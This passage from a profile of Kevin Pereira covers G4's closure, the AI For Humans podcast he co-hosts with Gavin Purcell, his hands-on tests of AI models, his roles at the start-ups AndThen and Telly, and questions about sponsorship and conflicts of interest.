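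Comcast closed G4 on October 16, 25 days after his last show. Dave Scott, who ran the Comcast division responsible for G4, wrote in a memo that viewership was low and that the network had "not achieved sustainable financial results." Some people online blamed an X-Play host who had criticised sexism among the viewers, but every former employee the Post asked rejected that, and one said the ratings had never been good. Next TV's *Comcast Shuts Down G4 TV ... Again* put the loss at 45 jobs, while a worker quoted by Epps put it at 150. The larger number probably includes contractors, who made up about 80 percent of the workforce, according to the Post. Comcast scheduled the channel to go off the air on November 9, according to The Desk's *Comcast sets November date for G4 shut down* (2022). Creed had hosted Attack of the Show! for less than four weeks, including a scheduled two-week break.

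## AI For Humans and work for AI companies since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after G4 closed. Pereira had already been playing with more primitive forms of AI for years, according to Fast Company Middle East. ChatGPT led him to work again with Gavin Purcell, who had stayed in touch after leaving G4 in 2008.

Purcell had spent much of the intervening time in late-night television. He told Digiday that after the call from Jimmy Fallon's manager, he wrote down what he thought *Late Night* should do differently and soon heard that the producer Lorne Michaels wanted to meet him. He helped launch Fallon's version of the show, followed him to *The Tonight Show*, eventually became its showrunner (the producer who runs a programme day to day) and left in late 2020. His speaker biography for NATPE Global, a television industry conference, also lists several Emmys, the series *I Love You,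 America* and work for the online publisher Vox Media, but gives no dates for them.

Purcell also told Digiday that people would come to rely on curators, because nobody could keep up with everything online. He was thinking of bloggers, but he and Pereira later played a similar role for AI news.

Their first AI project was a visual guessing game similar to Wordle, for which they used AI to make hundreds of thousands of questions and tens of thousands of pictures. By the time they had tested a prototype, they were more excited about discussing what else AI could do. Purcell thought most AI coverage was too technical to pass on to the friends and relatives who kept asking them about AI. When they launched AI For Humans in April 2023, they worried that they would soon run out of things to talk about, but AI companies kept providing new material.

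### Robocop against the Terminator

In May 2023 the show staged a debate between two fictional experts about whether Robocop or the Terminator would win a fight to the death. Pereira and Purcell created Robocop's defender with Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini, and the Terminator's with ChatGPT. They prompted the chatbots to write arguments and to invent names and backstories for the sort of experts who might weigh in. The chatbots came up with Dr. Ehyaigh (pronounced "AI"), who had a doctorate in film studies from Berkeley, and the Cambridge-educated Dr. Cinebotik.

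Dr. Ehyaigh argued that Robocop could think, feel and adapt. Dr. Cinebotik replied that these were weaknesses, since the Terminator wasted no time on doubts. Dr. Ehyaigh then kept repeating that Robocop was versatile, without giving an example. Fast Company's writer gave the win to Dr. Cinebotik, despite a laboured comparison involving a refrigerator in a marathon.

The debate between Bard and ChatGPT would have taught someone who had never used a chatbot more than a definition of generative AI would. It showed that a chatbot can invent an expert with convincing credentials, argue whichever side its user picks, and keep producing fluent sentences after it has run out of points. It was not a fair test of the two chatbots, because it was a single debate on prompts the hosts had written.

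The show's hosts talk with characters whose lines come from a chatbot. ElevenLabs, a text-to-speech service, provides the voices. Early co-hosts included Gash, an aggressive shock jock, and a Santa Claus who explained how to use AI for the holidays.

Similar software can copy a real person's voice. In October 2023 the hosts cloned the streamer Bruce Greene's voice for a game "WITH PERMISSION," according to the episode notes collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI For Humans*. Two weeks later the co-host was "AI John Lennon," and the notes don't mention permission.

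In other early episodes, chatbots wrote best-man speeches and competed to invent a Halloween treat. A regular segment was called "The Dumb Thing We Did With AI This Week." The show also had serious guests, including the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose and Mikey Shulman, a co-founder of the music generator Suno.

### Growth and a faster schedule

Fast Company reported in early 2024 that the show's audience had risen 300 percent since November 2023, though it had not yet reached the top 20 technology podcasts on iTunes. The magazine also reported that a clip of the hosts praising Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had two million views on TikTok.

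More recent audience numbers are estimates. Around the start of June 2026, the podcast directory CastFox ranked the show 75th among technology podcasts in the United States. From the show's chart positions in 19 countries, CastFox guessed that each episode reached between 38,000 and 139,000 listeners within about a month, a range that presumably leaves out people who watch on YouTube. Even the low end would be a respectable audience for a show of this kind, though far smaller than those of the top shows.

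The hosts now advertise their show a little more boldly. Fast Company wrote in a headline that AI For Humans "may be" the most entertaining way to learn about AI, and the show's description in 2024 quoted this accurately. The description on StationLM's *AI For Humans* page, which listed 197 episodes by July 2026, omits "may be."

In the autumn of 2023 the show came out weekly and usually ran for more than an hour. By the spring of 2026 it generally came out twice a week, in episodes of about half an hour, most of them about the latest releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This has left less time for experiments such as a staged debate about Robocop, which is a pity because they set the show apart from the many podcasts that cover model releases.

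The newsletter has more room for explanation. On November 2, 2026, AI For Humans' *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026) explained why Alphabet had lost about $500 billion in market value days earlier. Alphabet's business had brought in about $42 billion in cash over the quarter, but the company had spent about $51 billion on capital equipment, mostly for AI. The newsletter concluded that investment in AI is a bubble, because money is going in faster than AI can pay it back, but that the technology and the demand for it are real.

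The sentence "I think we're in an AI investment bubble" in the November issue of AI For Humans is unsigned, so it shouldn't count as Pereira's opinion. Purcell may have written it, since a July issue that is also in the first person ends with Purcell's name. The November issue also announced a documentary about what AI is doing to children's education. The announcement used the words "this time" about the subject, which implies that the hosts had made at least one documentary before.

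### What Pereira himself has said

Pereira likes to judge AI's progress by comparing what the same prompt produces at different times. In early 2024 he told Fast Company that if he had asked the image generator Midjourney for horses on roller skates the previous autumn, the result might have looked "kind of like" that, but the same prompt now produced a photorealistic herd. The comparison is a good way to show newcomers how fast AI image generation is improving, though it doesn't show much about whether AI can be trusted with facts.

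His July 2026 tests of GPT Live, OpenAI's voice model, were more revealing. StationLM's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Is Here. And It's Really Freaking Good* (2026) includes a machine transcript of the episode. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, and the list of highlights seems to confuse the two men, but they use each other's names so often that most passages are easy to attribute.

Pereira had seen a clip in which the model miscounted the letter E in "seventeen." He suspected the user had picked the wrong model, so he tried it himself. The model found two (there are four). He then had it spell the word aloud while counting, and it still found two, although the written transcript showed every letter separately. He also told it to stay silent until he said a code phrase, but it answered at once. Overall, he was "whelmed," though he thought its live translation was good enough to use while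 travelling, which he couldn't say for the Google and Apple versions.

He was similarly practical about Grok 4.5, a cheap new model from Elon Musk's xAI. After using it for most of a night on his own project, he had Anthropic's more capable Fable model review the code. According to Fable's review, the code was messy but worked. Pereira concluded that people who had put off building a website or an app because of the cost could now try, as long as they didn't expect clean code.

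This is useful consumer advice, and he had done some work to get it. But the "Really Freaking Good" in the episode's headline rested mostly on OpenAI's benchmarks and other people's first impressions. Pereira told listeners that GPT-5.6 had "literally just" come out as they were recording and that he had yet to try it properly. According to Fast Company, both hosts see tempering the hype as part of their job, but they are also convinced that much of it is justified. Tempering it is difficult when the show has to explain a new release within hours.

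Pereira builds AI projects as well as reviewing them. In March 2026 he released Generative DOOM, an open-source, AI-powered version of the classic shooting game. In August 2024 the show had covered a research system that generated Doom on the fly. In the July 2026 episode he predicted that games would soon combine a conventional engine with a live AI model that fills in buildings and pedestrians. He had just tried a crude version for a few seconds, playing as a walking hamburger in an AI-generated city on Mars.

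Pereira's clearest remark on jobs came early, when he told Fast Company that people "woke up one morning" to find lawyers and writers worried about their industries. He didn't say whether the worry was justified. The show returned to the question in a November 2025 episode titled "AI Job Losses Are Real. Don't Panic (Yet)," but the two hosts share that title, so it isn't evidence of Pereira's own view.

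In July 2026, Pereira recalled that Meta had got into trouble with its employees for recording their mouse clicks and keystrokes, then said this was "paying dividends" because Meta's new model was good at operating devices. He was explaining why the model worked, and mentioned the workers' objection only in passing. He was just as relaxed about low-quality AI pictures. He said some of the *Seinfeld* memes going around were "slop," and that was fine because they made ordinary people want to try the tools.

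His views on safety and regulation are less clear. The show has covered both since its first year, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Pereira and Purcell wrote in their *AI For Humans* show notes of "big questions" about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2026 the hosts covered a White House proposal to approve new models before release and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model.

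Pereira is not known for any view on alignment and has made no claim to expertise in it. He doesn't discuss it in the Fast Company interview, and Podbean's summary of a 2024 conversation with Kevin Rose, his old co-host, mentions only the "challenges and opportunities" of AI. He may well have said more on AI For Humans, which runs to well over a hundred hours.

The hosts usually raise an alarm and then dismiss it with a joke, as in the February 2026 title "SuperIntelligence Is Coming. We're Fine." This keeps a nervous audience listening, but a listener could finish without knowing whether either host thinks the danger is real.

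Purcell has been more explicit than Pereira about how he would like the public to see AI. He told Fast Company that entertainment needed an opposite to *Black Mirror* and *The Terminator*, a popular story about what AI could do for medicine, education and access to legal information. He also covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI without Pereira in May 2026.

### AndThen and Telly

By then the two men were working at an AI company themselves. AndThen, a Los Angeles start-up founded in 2025, makes games that people play by talking to AI characters. a16z speedrun's *AndThen* lists five employees, including Purcell as chief executive and Rex Sorgatz, a software builder who had already sold or otherwise exited one company, as co-founder. It gives Pereira's title as "Chief of Whimsy" without describing the role.

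A person writes each scenario, including its backstory and rules, and gets a byline. AI voices the characters and answers whatever the player says, while what the company calls "narrative guardrails" keep the conversation on course. The formats include game shows and mysteries. In a launch note on *AndThen*'s Product Hunt page, Purcell promised five games at first, a few more each week, and later tools for the public to make their own. One player enjoyed the games but couldn't stop a character named Larry from blowing up. The games seem similar to the Robocop debate, except that the listener now takes part.

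Pereira and Purcell were demonstrating AndThen on the podcast by August 2025. In December their show notes still included an invitation to sign up for launch news, so it probably opened to the public around the end of the year or later. The invitation was gone by March 2026. AndThen's Product Hunt page shows seven followers, a poor start, though people could also find the games through the podcast.

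Pereira's Speedrun profile also lists him as an angel investor and as head of AI product at Telly, which gives away televisions with a second screen that shows advertising. The profile must date from 2025 or later because it includes his title at AndThen, but it doesn't give his start date at Telly or describe his work there. It is unclear whether he still holds either job.

If Pereira does run AI products at Telly, the role is more substantial than "Chief of Whimsy" and unexpected for someone with no engineering background. But he has spent years explaining gadgets to people at home, so it is reasonable for him to decide what an AI product should do for them.

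### Sponsors and disclosure

AI For Humans got its first sponsor, the AI management tool Supermanage, in the autumn of 2023. HP and Intel sponsored several episodes in April and May 2026 to promote a powerful HP laptop. In one of them, on May 15, Purcell described his setup for running AI models on his own computer, a use that benefits from such a laptop. The first line of the episode notes acknowledges both sponsors, but it's hard to tell whether the topic would have come up that week without them.

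The November newsletter, an issue about AI investment running ahead of its returns, carried an advertisement from the software company HubSpot for a guide to more than 200 ways of making money with AI. The ad included the line "Your next income stream is waiting." The sponsorship evidently didn't prevent the newsletter from calling the investment a bubble. But the ad was the sort of hype the hosts say they want to tone down, and they took money to send it to readers who had come to them for help.

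Both men are careful to say when a recommendation is not an ad, but they also joke about wanting to be paid for it. Pereira recommended the discounted Grok 4.5 in the coding program Cursor with "hashtag not an ad, but Lord, I wish it was," and Purcell made much the same joke about the video editor CapCut. They are being honest, and the jokes are funny, but any company listening learns that a friendly mention could lead to a deal. The hosts also sell talks to organisations and have offered consulting. Payments from listeners through Patreon provide some income that doesn't depend on pleasing AI companies.

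AndThen creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Speedrun belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which normally invests in the start-ups Speedrun accepts. The firm opposed SB 1047, and Pereira and Purcell's notes for August 2024 included a headline about its opposition. AndThen didn't exist yet, so the connection can't have affected their coverage of that bill, but it could affect how they cover future bills.

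The August 29, 2025 episode is a good example of how they handle it. It included what its notes called "yet another demo of our very own new start-up," a link to "Our SpeedRun Photo," Andreessen Horowitz's list of the top 100 generative AI apps and an update to OpenAI's voice technology. A regular listener would have known that the hosts had a company and which programme it was in. My Podcast Data doesn't record whether the hosts explained on air that the list came from the firm behind that programme.

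In July 2026 they reviewed GPT Live, a talking AI that could be a supplier or a competitor to AndThen, but neither host mentioned AndThen. Pereira also joked that OpenAI would let people bond with the voice and then read them ads unless they paid $20. He didn't mention Telly, whose business is advertising in the home. He may have left both companies by then, in which case he had nothing to disclose.

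When Pereira calls a new AI tool fast, cheap and surprisingly capable, listeners can check whether its maker sponsors the show, but they have no easy way to check whether he owns part of it. Neither his Speedrun profile nor the notes to these episodes name any company he has invested in. He may have disclosed some of his investments on air, and they may have nothing to do with AI.
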